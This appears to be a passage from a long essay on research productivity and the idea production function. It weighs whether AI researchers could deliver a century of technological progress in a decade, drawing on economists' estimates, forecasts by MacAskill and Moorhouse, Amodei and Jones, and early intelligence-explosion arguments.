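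Between 1985 and 2006, the gain per published clinical trial on cancer fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one. It had risen over the previous decade, which resembles the exception for young disciplines in the tests of Rescher's law. From 1975 onward, productivity fell by a factor of 4.8 measured per clinical trial, but only 1.2 measured per cancer publication of any kind. The medical results are the weakest evidence here, because the number of papers can rise for reasons unrelated to effort, such as pressure on scientists to publish.

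Bloom and colleagues then checked whether their chosen fields were unusual. Among 469 listed companies with data covering three decades, research effort rose 3.8-fold on average, while sales growth per researcher fell by a factor of 9. Research productivity rose at about 12 percent of the companies. Sales can grow for many reasons besides research, so these figures are better evidence that the decline is widespread than of its exact size.

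All these estimates set λ to 1. With λ at 0.75, research productivity for the economy halves every 17 years instead of every 13. But effort must still double about every 13 years to keep growth steady, since at that value doubling the effort raises the pace by less than double. Bloom and colleagues add that λ is probably lower for a sudden expansion than for a gradual one, because a field that grows slowly has time to train people and divide up the work.

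### Why chips and the whole economy differ

The estimates of β suggest that improvements are easier to find for chips than for the whole economy, even though research productivity has fallen slightly faster for chips. The last column gives the returns to research, which equal 1/β when λ is 1.

| Field | Effort must double every | β | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy, 1930–2015 | 13 years | 3.4 | 0.3 |
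| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 10 years | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yields, breeding research only, 1969–2009 | 7 years | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 11 years | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Wheat yields, breeding research only | 11 years | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Cotton yields, breeding research only | 21 years | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Sales of listed companies, three decades | 6 years | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The published version of the paper lowered the estimate for the economy from 3.4 to 3.1, which makes little difference to the comparison. The same percentage gain takes about 15 percent more effort after chip density doubles, and roughly ten times as much effort after the technology of the whole economy doubles. Chip research became so much harder only because density doubled more than 21 times in 43 years, a period in which TFP did not double. A 15 percent increase repeated 21 times multiplies the effort by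 about 18.

Companies kept paying for those doublings because so many industries use chips. Rapidly growing demand made it worthwhile to expand research by nearly 7 percent a year, and the low β meant that each expansion produced a large improvement. Aircraft speed may be the opposite case, where a high β slowed progress.

Some of the difference between fields comes from the units, however. TFP measures economic output directly, whereas a chip with twice as many transistors is not twice as useful. If the usefulness of chips grew at only half the rate of their density, β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2 for the same history. The time in which effort must double doesn't depend on the choice of units. Chips and the whole economy have much closer doubling times, at 10 and 13 years, so a year of progress at the usual pace has required effort to grow by about 7 percent for chips and 5 percent for the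 economy.

β still matters for forecasts because it determines how much extra progress a given increase in effort will produce. The values in the table span a 36-fold range, from 0.2 to 7.2, so there is little reason to assume that a new technology will behave like the average of the economy. Forecasts of AI improving its own software therefore depend on estimates of r for that software in particular.

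Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, and concede that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" In an example from an OECD chapter on the dispute, a constant research effort adds the same number of bushels per acre every year. The percentage gain shrinks as yields rise, so research productivity falls by Bloom and colleagues' measure. Critics reply that the researchers are achieving just as much as before.

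## Could falling research productivity have another cause?

The usual explanation for falling research productivity is that people make the easy discoveries first. But the decline could also come from measuring progress in percentages, hiring less able researchers, or having institutions and markets that waste good ideas. The cause matters for forecasts because AIs doing research would remove only some of these causes.

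### Percentages or fixed amounts

Clancy's OECD chapter illustrates the dispute over units with American corn yields. From 1980 to 2008, research effort was roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year from about 100, so annual growth slowed from 1.5 percent to about 1 percent. Those 28 years count as 28 years of progress if a year of progress means 1.5 bushels per acre, but as about 24 if it means 1.5 percent.

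The economist Thomas Philippon thinks that whole economies grow in the same way. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he sets American total factor productivity (TFP) at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That was 2.45 percent growth at first, but only about 1.2 percent once TFP had doubled.

Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to total factor productivity (TFP) from 1947 to 1983, then extended both to 2019. The two fitted the early data equally well, but the line stayed close to actual TFP while the exponential far overshot it. Across 23 countries since 1890, the exponential's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the line's.

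Exponential growth also implies that output per hour would now be twice as high if the American productivity boom of the 1930s had come twenty years earlier, which Philippon finds implausible. Under additive growth, it would be about 15 percent higher.

If productivity growth is additive, "a century in a decade" would require slower growth than if it is exponential. By one of Philippon's measures, American TFP had reached 3 by 2020 and was rising by 0.027 a year. Another century at that pace would take it to 5.7, or 1.9 times its 2020 level, whereas growth of 1.25 percent a year would multiply it by 3.5. Fitting the 1.9-fold increase into a decade would take growth of 6.6 percent a year, compared with 13 percent for the 3.5-fold increase.

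Critics doubt that the evidence for linear growth is as strong as it looks. *Report likelihood ratios*, a forum post, calculates that American total factor productivity data since 1954 are about 50 times as probable under the linear model as under the exponential one. However, most of that advantage comes from the size of yearly fluctuations, which have shrunk in percentage terms. When both models allow for this, the ratio drops to 1.56, which would move someone from even odds to 61 percent confidence in the linear model.

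Longer periods are harder for the linear model to explain. Philippon has to let the line steepen in the late 1600s, around 1830 and around 1930, and he links the later breaks to new technologies such as electricity. *Is growth linear, not exponential?* objects that the model doesn't explain how often these breaks occur or how large they are. Extra breaks also help almost any curve fit the data. *Report likelihood ratios* allowed an exponential the same number of breaks, and the exponential fitted Britain's long-run record far better than the line did.

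In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) answer part of this criticism. They start by giving the additive model only a 10 percent probability, then update on how well each model forecasts American TFP ten years ahead. By 2022 the additive model's probability is close to 100 percent, even when the size of the fluctuations can change over time. Their data begin in 1890, so this supports additive growth over the past century but doesn't settle whether earlier growth was additive.

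Even if growth is additive, research productivity has fallen. When β is 1 in the idea production function, constant effort produces constant yearly gains, because percentage growth falls exactly as fast as the level of technology rises. That describes corn from 1980 to 2008, when effort was constant. In the American economy, however, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If the yearly gain in TFP stayed the same, the gain per researcher fell 23-fold. Bloom and colleagues, who measured growth in percentages, found a 41-fold fall. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that additive growth does not solve the research productivity puzzle.

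The choice of unit matters much more for computer chips. Between 1971 and 2014, the percentage improvement per researcher fell by a factor of 18. But chip density doubled more than 21 times, so the number of transistors that each researcher added to a chip per year rose more than 100,000-fold.

### Less able researchers

If the most able people go into research first, adding more researchers lowers their average ability, which could also reduce research productivity. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates that the share of American workers in research has tripled since 1960, and that researchers' average ability fell by 49 percent between 1960 and 2017.

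Ekerdt and Wu infer ability from pay. Researchers who move to other work earn less than those who stay, which suggests that people on the edge of the profession are less able than its average member. The spread of researchers' pay has also widened, as it would if expansion had brought in weaker researchers. Most of the estimated decline in ability comes from the growth of college education, while the share of graduates who go into research has fallen.

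Bloom and colleagues' adjustment for pay corrects for only part of any decline in researchers' ability. If the ability of graduates in general falls, average graduate pay falls with it, and the adjustment does not capture the decline.

In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence that doesn't depend on pay. Scientists and engineers in a survey group first interviewed in 1997 had lower test scores than those in a 1979 group, while other workers' scores did not show the same drop. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also received about 43 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that the later inventors may have had less experience. New researchers may also have more to learn before they can contribute, which would itself be a way for ideas to get harder to find.

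At the rate Bloom and colleagues estimate, research productivity halves every 13 years, so it halved a little over four times between 1960 and 2017. Even a halving of ability would account for only about one of those halvings.

The fall in researchers' average ability has a larger effect on long-run forecasts because it is temporary. It should stop once the share of people in research stops rising. Ekerdt and Wu calculate that separating this effect from the permanent difficulty of research makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high. Applying that factor to the economy's returns to research, r, would raise the estimate from 0.31 to about 0.57.

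The accuracy of the pay-based estimate depends on how closely pay tracks research ability. According to Nintil, a blog on science and technology, pay probably doesn't track ability in universities, where a brilliant scientist may earn about the same as a mediocre one, but companies probably match pay to results more closely.

### Institutions and markets

*Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel every year without accelerating. The engine may be reaching its limits, the car may be climbing a hill, or it may need repairs, and it's impossible to tell which from fuel use and speed alone. The data are similarly consistent with a high β, a low λ, or an economy that gets less output from each new idea. Bloom and colleagues attribute the decline to β only after making assumptions about the other two.

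Research productivity may be falling because research is badly organised. Clancy's chapter lists several proposed causes, including companies' retreat from basic science, the ageing of the scientific workforce and the use of citations to judge scientists. Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* argues that people may have become worse at finding ideas even though their tools have improved.

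Science shows signs of trouble. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine went to work published in the previous twenty years. Today the share is about half. The list of most-cited papers also changes more slowly in larger fields. Badly run institutions could cause both trends, but so could problems getting harder. Recent changes in institutions can't explain the whole decline in research productivity, because it has been falling since the 1930s.

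Alternatively, researchers may still be producing good ideas while the economy makes poor use of them. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, argues this using a study by the economist Teresa Fort and colleagues, who linked American companies' research spending to their patents. The average company's ratio of patents to research spending was about 50 percent higher than in 1977, but the data vary too much to establish that the ratio rose.

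More patents could just mean more trivial ones, so Fort and colleagues also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. That pattern suggests that other inventors built on them. Companies now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977.

Yet the stock market's reaction to a typical new patent has shrunk, which suggests that inventions have become less profitable. An essay in Asterisk connects this to work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that individual companies' productivity grew as fast as before while the less productive ones gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of a related decline in competition to lagging companies' failure to catch up with the leaders. The essay tentatively suggests market power, regulation and poor access to finance as reasons for that failure.

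*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), the newer version of the main study, again finds that patents per unit of research are rising. It also finds a fairly steady relationship between a company's growth in patents and its growth in output per worker. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. This supports the view that research still yields benefits, but it weakens the claim that companies now gain less from each invention.

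Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, because companies can split the same work into more patents or protect inventions they would once have left unpatented. The breakthrough measure helps, but it depends on the wording of patents rather than on what the inventions can do. The market explanation also works poorly for chips, because a chip's density doesn't depend on which company gains market share, and each doubling still takes far more research than it did in 1971.

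### Checking the measurements

Nintil tested whether the chip result depends on how Bloom and colleagues counted research. Their series combines very different companies, and Intel's spending dominates it. Intel increased its research spending 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD increased its spending 2.4-fold. Between 2016 and 2020, AMD's processors improved about sixfold on a speed test, while Intel's improved 1.5-fold. Perhaps Intel had become inefficient, rather than chips in general becoming harder to improve.

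AMD, however, relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, so its own budget leaves out much of the research behind them. Nintil redid the calculation with only TSMC and suppliers of chipmaking equipment. This also removed spending on chip design, which has goals other than density, such as saving power. Research spending by this group rose about 15-fold from 1995 to 2015, or 8-fold after adjusting for researchers' pay. Density kept doubling at the same rate, so research productivity still fell by a factor of 8.

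Nintil accepts the result but questions the explanation. A modern particle collider is far more complex than Marie Curie's laboratory, but its builders also have computers and better materials. β is positive only if problems get harder faster than tools improve, and Nintil knows of no good reason to expect that.

In *Is Science Slowing Down?*, a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argues that the decline needs no special explanation. He thinks people should expect exponentially growing effort to produce steady progress unless they have evidence otherwise. New elements, for example, have become harder to discover. One man found phosphorus in the seventeenth century by experimenting with urine, while element 117 required an international team and a specially made isotope of calcium, and lasted for milliseconds.

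A reply, *Constant growth rates in response to exponentially increasing inputs is the null*, points out that such examples show only that effort has grown faster than results. The relationship could be quadratic instead of exponential. If the total effort needed grows with the square of the number of steps, reaching step 10 takes 100 units and reaching step 100 takes 10,000. If it doubles with each step, reaching step 10 takes about 1,000 units and reaching step 100 takes a 31-digit number of units.

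The same reply describes one way an exponential relationship could arise. Suppose someone throws darts blindly at a wall and measures how close the best one has come to a line. Halving that distance takes, on average, twice as many throws in total. Research would follow this pattern if it were mostly blind search, but scientists use earlier results to decide where to look next. Alexander's argument therefore gives good reason not to be surprised by the decline, but doesn't establish how large β is or whether it will stay constant.

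### If the new researchers are AI systems

A company can run thousands of copies of a trained AI system, each as capable as the original. What the copies achieve will depend partly on why human research productivity fell.

If discoveries really are getting harder, AI copies will face the same difficulty as human researchers. A large increase in effort would speed up progress at first, but the pace would then fall unless effort kept growing. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, argue that an AI workforce could expand quickly enough to speed up economic growth about tenfold.

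If research productivity has fallen partly because researchers' average ability has fallen, AI removes that part of the decline. With r at 0.57, each doubling of total research would raise the level of technology by 48 percent, compared with 24 percent at 0.31. The gain could be even larger if most progress comes from a few exceptional researchers, because companies could make many copies of an equally capable AI. But identical copies may have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, which would lower λ.

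In the simplest additive case, with β and λ both equal to 1, ten times the research effort would produce ten times the absolute gain each year. In the United States, however, yearly gains stayed about the same while research effort rose 23-fold. Philippon thinks growth is additive because most discoveries do little to speed up later ones. For example, a microscope can lead to a new medicine, but the medicine doesn't help anyone build a better microscope. AI could be an exception if better AI systems help build their successors.

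If markets are the obstacle, AI systems could produce many more inventions without much effect on TFP. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that adding many AI researchers is enough to raise growth only if low output per researcher is what limits it. If institutions are the obstacle, AI could even make matters worse. *How AI Could Slow Scientific Progress* points out that the number of papers published annually rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 while progress stayed constant or slowed, and AI makes it easier to write papers.

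Both obstacles should matter less for AI research. A company that finds a better training method can use it in its next model without waiting for a journal to publish it or for customers to adopt it.

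## Could AI researchers deliver a century of progress in a decade?

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the most detailed argument that AI researchers could deliver a century of progress in a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while AI research effort grows many times faster. Once AI systems contribute as much research as people do, total effort will grow at nearly the AI rate. The paper uses an idea production function to convert that growth into years of progress.

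The decade they describe starts soon after AI reaches parity with human researchers, which they think is likely within twenty years and could happen within a few. New research may also take some years to change technology, which would delay the century of progress but not prevent it.

### How fast AI research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply two trends to estimate how fast the number of running copies of an AI model could grow. The first is the falling cost of running a model of a given ability. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. By early 2025, processing as many with a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in less than three years, which they round to tenfold a year. The second trend is the computing power available for running models, which grows about 2.5-fold a year. If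 developers used both gains to run more copies of an equally able model, the number of copies would grow 25-fold a year.

They treat each copy as a fixed amount of research effort, so AI research effort also grows 25-fold. They consider this an underestimate, because developers could use some of the gains to make each AI researcher smarter. In some fields, exceptional human researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their colleagues.

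These inputs date from early 2025, and newer data from Epoch AI are mostly higher. In early 2026, Epoch counted AI chips from all the major designers and found that their total computing power was growing about 3.3-fold a year. Its 2025 study found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score.

Prices are an imperfect guide to efficiency, however, because they also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. Without that effect, the tenfold fall in cost becomes 7.4-fold, and the number of copies grows about 19-fold a year. One of their footnotes gives a less favourable estimate, that halving the cost of running a model takes four times the effective compute in training. A tenfold yearly rise in effective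 compute would then cut running costs only 3.2-fold, and the number of copies would grow 8-fold.

All of these rates are above the one that their cautious case needs. In that case, power shortages have stopped training runs from getting any bigger by the time AI reaches parity, and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement. Algorithms get 2.5 times as efficient each year instead of 3, and computing power for running models doubles instead of growing 2.5-fold. AI research effort then grows 2.5 × 2 = 5-fold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (One passage in the paper says ten billion-fold, but the table and the calculation both use ten million.)

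At that rate, AI contributes a fifth as much research effort as humans one year before parity and five times as much one year after. Total effort rises from 1.2 times the human effort in the year before parity to 2 times at parity, 6 times a year later, and 26 times the year after that. Without AI, total effort would have grown by about 12 percent over the same three years.

### Converting effort into years of progress

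MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4 in the idea production function, so the pace of progress is proportional to S^0.75 / A^2.4, where S is research effort and A is the level of technology.

They first calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. Making progress ten times as fast immediately requires 21.5 times the effort, because 21.5^0.75 is 10. Problems then also get harder ten times as fast, so effort has to grow 40 percent a year instead of 4 to keep up. Over ten years, the total increase is 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620-fold. Without the initial jump, effort has to roughly double every year, a rise of about a thousandfold over the decade.

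If A starts at 1 and S is expressed as a multiple of the initial human effort, the equation can be rearranged so that A^2.4 rises by 0.03 × S^0.75 a year, where 0.03 is β times the reference rate. A century of ordinary progress raises A to about 3.5 and A^2.4 to about 20, so the yearly values of S^0.75 must add up to roughly 640 to match it.

If human research grows 4 percent a year, matching a century of its progress in a decade requires S^0.75 to average 64 over that decade, where S is the size of the research workforce relative to today's. A workforce 256 times today's size, held constant for ten years, would be enough.

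In the cautious case, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that technology would improve about 50-fold in the decade, which they equate to more than 300 years of progress. Solving the equation exactly, with total effort starting at twice the human level, gives a 41-fold improvement, or just under 300 years. The first century of progress takes about five years. By then, progress is close to its long-run pace of 40 times the reference rate, because effort is growing 40 times as fast as before when both rates are compounded continuously.

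The other pair of values that fits the historical record, λ = 1 and β = 3.1, gives a similar result of about 330 years.

If AI progress slowed 100-fold, research effort would still grow far faster than before, as MacAskill and Moorhouse also say, but not fast enough to deliver a century of progress in a decade. Growing 25-fold a year is an increase of 2,400 percent, and a hundredth of that is 24 percent. Starting from parity, 24 percent annual growth would produce about 27 years of progress in ten.

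### If extra researchers help less and less

A workforce ten million times as large is far outside the range of the data used to estimate the exponents, which cover a 23-fold rise in research effort over about 85 years. Taken literally, λ = 0.75 implies that a sudden ten million-fold increase would speed up progress about 180,000-fold, to a century of progress every five hours, until rising difficulty slowed it down.

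MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. A growing AI workforce would first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide up. The remaining tasks would be increasingly hard to divide, until almost nothing was left except waiting for experiments that had to run one after another. The pace of progress would then rise with the logarithm of effort instead of a power of it.

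The scale is chosen so that a small increase in effort has the same effect in both versions. The logarithmic pace is then 1 + 0.75 × ln(S), in multiples of the current pace. Doubling effort multiplies the pace by 1.68 under the power law and 1.52 under the logarithm, a difference that would be hard to detect in historical data. A tenfold increase in effort multiplies the pace by 5.6 and 2.7, and a ten-million-fold increase multiplies it by 180,000 and 13.

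The pace reaches 13 only at the end of the decade, so the total could still fall short of a century of progress. The table gives the total progress over the ten years after parity, starting from twice the human level of effort. The last column adds rising difficulty to the logarithmic version, with β at 2.4 as in the power law.

| Total research effort each year | Power law | Logarithm, constant difficulty | Logarithm, rising difficulty |
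|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 97 years | 41 years | 27 years |
| Rises 5-fold (cautious case) | 300 years | 76 years | 40 years |
| Rises 25-fold | 680 years | 136 years | 54 years |

With rising difficulty, the logarithmic version yields less than a century of progress in a decade, even if effort grows 25-fold every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case "no longer seems clear" under this version, especially with rising difficulty. They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

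Neither version has been tested anywhere near this scale. The logarithm probably describes a sudden, large increase in similar researchers better than the power law does, since teams can divide a problem into only so many parts. But AI developers could also use their computing power to make each researcher faster or more able. A researcher who thinks ten times as fast can finish ten steps of an argument in the time another takes to finish one, without dividing the work.

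### Laboratories and slow experiments

Research also needs instruments, materials and people to handle them. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by splitting research effort into cognitive work, C, and physical work and equipment, P:

S = C^0.7 × P^0.3

The paper sets the exponent on cognitive work (γ) at 0.7 because wages make up about 70 percent of American spending on research and development. If physical inputs such as laboratories (P) stay constant, a tenfold pace requires cognitive work (C) to jump 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and then to grow 57 percent a year instead of 40. Over a decade, C would have to rise about 7,400-fold, which the paper rounds up to 10,000. The cautious case supplies a thousand times as much, which would produce about 180 years of progress even with no new laboratories.

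In this formula, thinking is a very good substitute for laboratory work. A ten million-fold increase in C raises S about 79,000-fold, as much as if the world had 79,000 times as many researchers and laboratories, even though no new laboratories have been built. Better planning can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed, but it's hard to believe it could reduce it that much.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another, and it is 1 in the formula above. At any lower value, a fixed amount of physical work caps research effort, however much thinking is added. At 0.5, with physical work at 30 percent, unlimited thinking multiplies research effort by only 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 and the pace of progress by 2.5.

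The limit rises if laboratories and equipment multiply too. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI and robots to expand industry very quickly. They estimate that a $100,000 robot that replaced workers earning $50,000 a year could pay for itself in under six months, because it could work about five times as many hours as an employee. In another example, automated factories that devote three quarters of their capacity to building more factories double in number about every 2.5 years.

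The next table shows how much these assumptions matter. In the first two rows, research has unlimited thinking from the first day, which is more than any AI system could provide. The last row uses the cautious case.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest immediate rise in pace | Progress in a decade, laboratories fixed | Progress in a decade, laboratories doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
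| 0.5 | 2.5-fold | 18 years | 42 years |
| 0.8 | 37-fold | 83 years | 122 years |
| 1 | no limit | 180 years | 200 years |

Whether AI researchers could deliver a century of progress in a decade therefore depends much more on this elasticity than on whether AI research effort grows 5-fold or 25-fold a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour in ordinary production. Research may be more flexible, since a scientist can choose an easier experiment, while a car factory can't make cars without steel. But an elasticity of 1 is a generous assumption for an adjustment meant to be cautious.

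MacAskill and Moorhouse give several replies to the objection that slow steps will limit the overall pace. One is that fast-moving fields could make up for slow ones in the average. This is arithmetically correct, but it changes what "a century of progress" means. If fields making up a tenth of research made a thousand years of progress in a decade and the rest made ten years, the average would be 109 years. Few people would call that a century of progress if medicine and energy had advanced only ten years.

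Their better reply is that abundant thinking would change how scientists use laboratories. AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. They could also reuse old data and, in fields such as materials science and robotics, replace some experiments with simulations. Einstein developed general relativity mainly through mathematics, thought experiments and years of concentration, with few new measurements. These are good reasons to expect an elasticity well above 0.5 in some fields, but they don't show that it is close to 1 across all of science.

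The philosopher David Thorstad makes the slow-step objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. If nine tenths of a process can speed up and the last tenth can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. Speeding up the nine tenths a hundredfold makes the whole process 9.2 times as fast, so speeding them up further adds little. By this reasoning, a century of progress in a decade is possible only if the steps that AI can't shorten take less than a tenth of the time research now takes. If they take 30 percent, research can become at most 3.3 times as fast.

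The calculation assumes that the steps stay the same, but better planning could remove some of them. It also applies only to a single chain of steps, and a laboratory that can't shorten a one-year experiment can still run a hundred of them at once.

Thorstad mainly argues against the *singularity hypothesis*, a stronger claim than MacAskill and Moorhouse's. It predicts that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. Thorstad argues that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and that physical limits such as energy and the size of atoms will slow growth. In an interview for Jacob Haimes's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said that a forecast of growth without acceleration is a different claim that needs a separate discussion. The cautious case for a century of progress in a decade doesn't depend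 on AI improving itself.

Two more of his objections are still relevant. One is that good ideas get harder to find, for AI researchers as well as for people. MacAskill and Moorhouse already include this effect through β, and the cautious case still produces almost 300 years of progress under the power law.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, weather prediction and protein folding. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times as intelligent. This objection matters less when developers use computing power to run more copies of an AI researcher, because ten copies do ten times as much work even if none is smarter. How much of that work is useful, and so how strong the objection is, depends on the choice between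 λ and the logarithm.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted a similar speed-up without using an idea production function. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, he counts the years from when the AI exists.

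Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system that is more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can both analyse data and direct experiments. He asks how much extra intelligence would help when other things are scarce. He thinks much of biology's progress comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, that give scientists new ways to measure or change living things. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines.

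He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

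His estimate stays near tenfold because experiments take time. Cells grow and animals age at their own speed, and scientists often need the result of one experiment to design the next. Research also depends on data that may not exist, and on people who have to approve trials or agree to take part. Getting a hundred years of progress in one year would require almost everything to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new equipment.

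This reasoning limits how short the period can be more than how much progress can happen in it. Suppose a new treatment needs five rounds of experiments and each round takes a year. More thinking can shorten those five years only by removing a round, but laboratories could develop a thousand treatments at the same time. Amodei therefore doubts that a century of progress in biology could happen in one year, but is open to the idea that a thousand years of it could happen in five or ten.

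Clinical trials can go faster when a drug has a large effect, though they are the usual example of a step that can't be sped up. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly better than existing treatments, so doctors need many patients and a long time to detect the difference. Some delays are purely administrative. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held the key advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the rules require 15 days' public notice.

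Amodei's tenfold estimate is an informed judgement, not a calculation, and it relies on discoveries he selected because they succeeded. CRISPR looks overdue in hindsight, but nobody knows how many similar ideas scientists could have pursued at the time without success. The estimate also covers only biology and medicine. Ageing and side effects that take decades to appear could delay parts of medicine even if discoveries came ten times as often.

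### Weak links in the wider economy

An invention raises TFP only when companies use it, and the rest of production limits how fast they can do that. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. People still have to decide which calculations are worth doing, even though computers can do them almost instantly.

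Jones calls the slow tasks *weak links*. Jones and Tonetti build a model in which every product requires many tasks and the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1. Even if machines did unlimited amounts of every task but one, total output would be no larger than the output of the remaining task. For example, software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, and with an elasticity of 0.5, an infinite amount of it would raise output by only about 2 percent.

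In this model, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the same tasks. They also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of their TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even if the machines already in use had improved as they did. Jones and Tonetti dated each task's automation using answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call heroic, and they warn that the draft's numbers may change.

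In the model, automation speeds itself up because machines take over tasks in research as well as in production. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth still reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, compared with about 2 percent over the past 150 years. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite around 2060. The model no longer describes a real economy at that point, but the date shows how long the weak links can delay very fast growth even when automation is this rapid.

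Achieving a century of progress in a decade requires TFP growth of about 13 percent a year, and the slower projection is far below that. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes an even smaller near-term effect from the same project, with output only 4 percent higher by 2040. Coey attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

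The two sides also assume different starting points for AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse begin their decade when AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, so many of the weak links are already gone. Jones and Tonetti model the years in which machines take over those tasks one at a time. Both forecasts could be right if decades of modest growth come before a century of progress in ten years. Jones expects large gains once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

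The disagreement is then mostly about dates. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) treats Jones's argument as a strong reason to expect little change in overall growth for ten or twenty years. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts much faster automation and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with the 13 percent it reports for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

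The 13 percent figure measures total output, which also rises when companies build more machines, so TFP would be growing more slowly. Economic totals can also understate technological progress because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, an industry can shrink as a share of the economy when it becomes very productive. They give the example of farming, which makes up less than 1 percent of American GDP after enormous gains in productivity.

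## What happens when AI improves the AI that does the research?

An older argument for very fast progress depends on AI speeding up its own improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now best known for his writing on the dangers of AI, made this argument in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes its central passage in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010).

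Suppose that computers double in speed every two years because each doubling takes engineers two years of work. Now suppose AI systems running on those computers replace the engineers. After the first doubling, the AI systems think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one. The following doublings take six months, three months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … years, which stays below four years however many doublings there are. The AI systems would complete ten doublings in just under four years, compared with twenty years at the old pace.

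In an earlier version, on a mailing list, Yudkowsky wrote that computing power would go to infinity four years after AI researchers matched people. Eugene Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, replied that computers were already running into limits because memory speed was hardly rising. Yudkowsky's essay put the date at 2021. Yudkowsky had marked the essay obsolete by the time Chalmers wrote about it.

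The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument eleven years before, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve every two years if there were twice as many computer scientists. He also assumed that society spends a fixed sum each year on machines that do the work of computer scientists. If the first year's spending adds a tenth to the research community, the community in this model becomes infinitely large after about 11 years.

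Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations had stopped being valid, but he thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold before that happened. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, lasers and the other advances of the previous hundred years in a single year. This comparison assumes that a hundred times the effort produces a hundred times the progress. With λ at 0.75, it would produce only about 32 times as much, even before problems got harder. Solomonoff suspected instead that the parts of one large machine would work together far better than separate people do.

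### The hidden assumption

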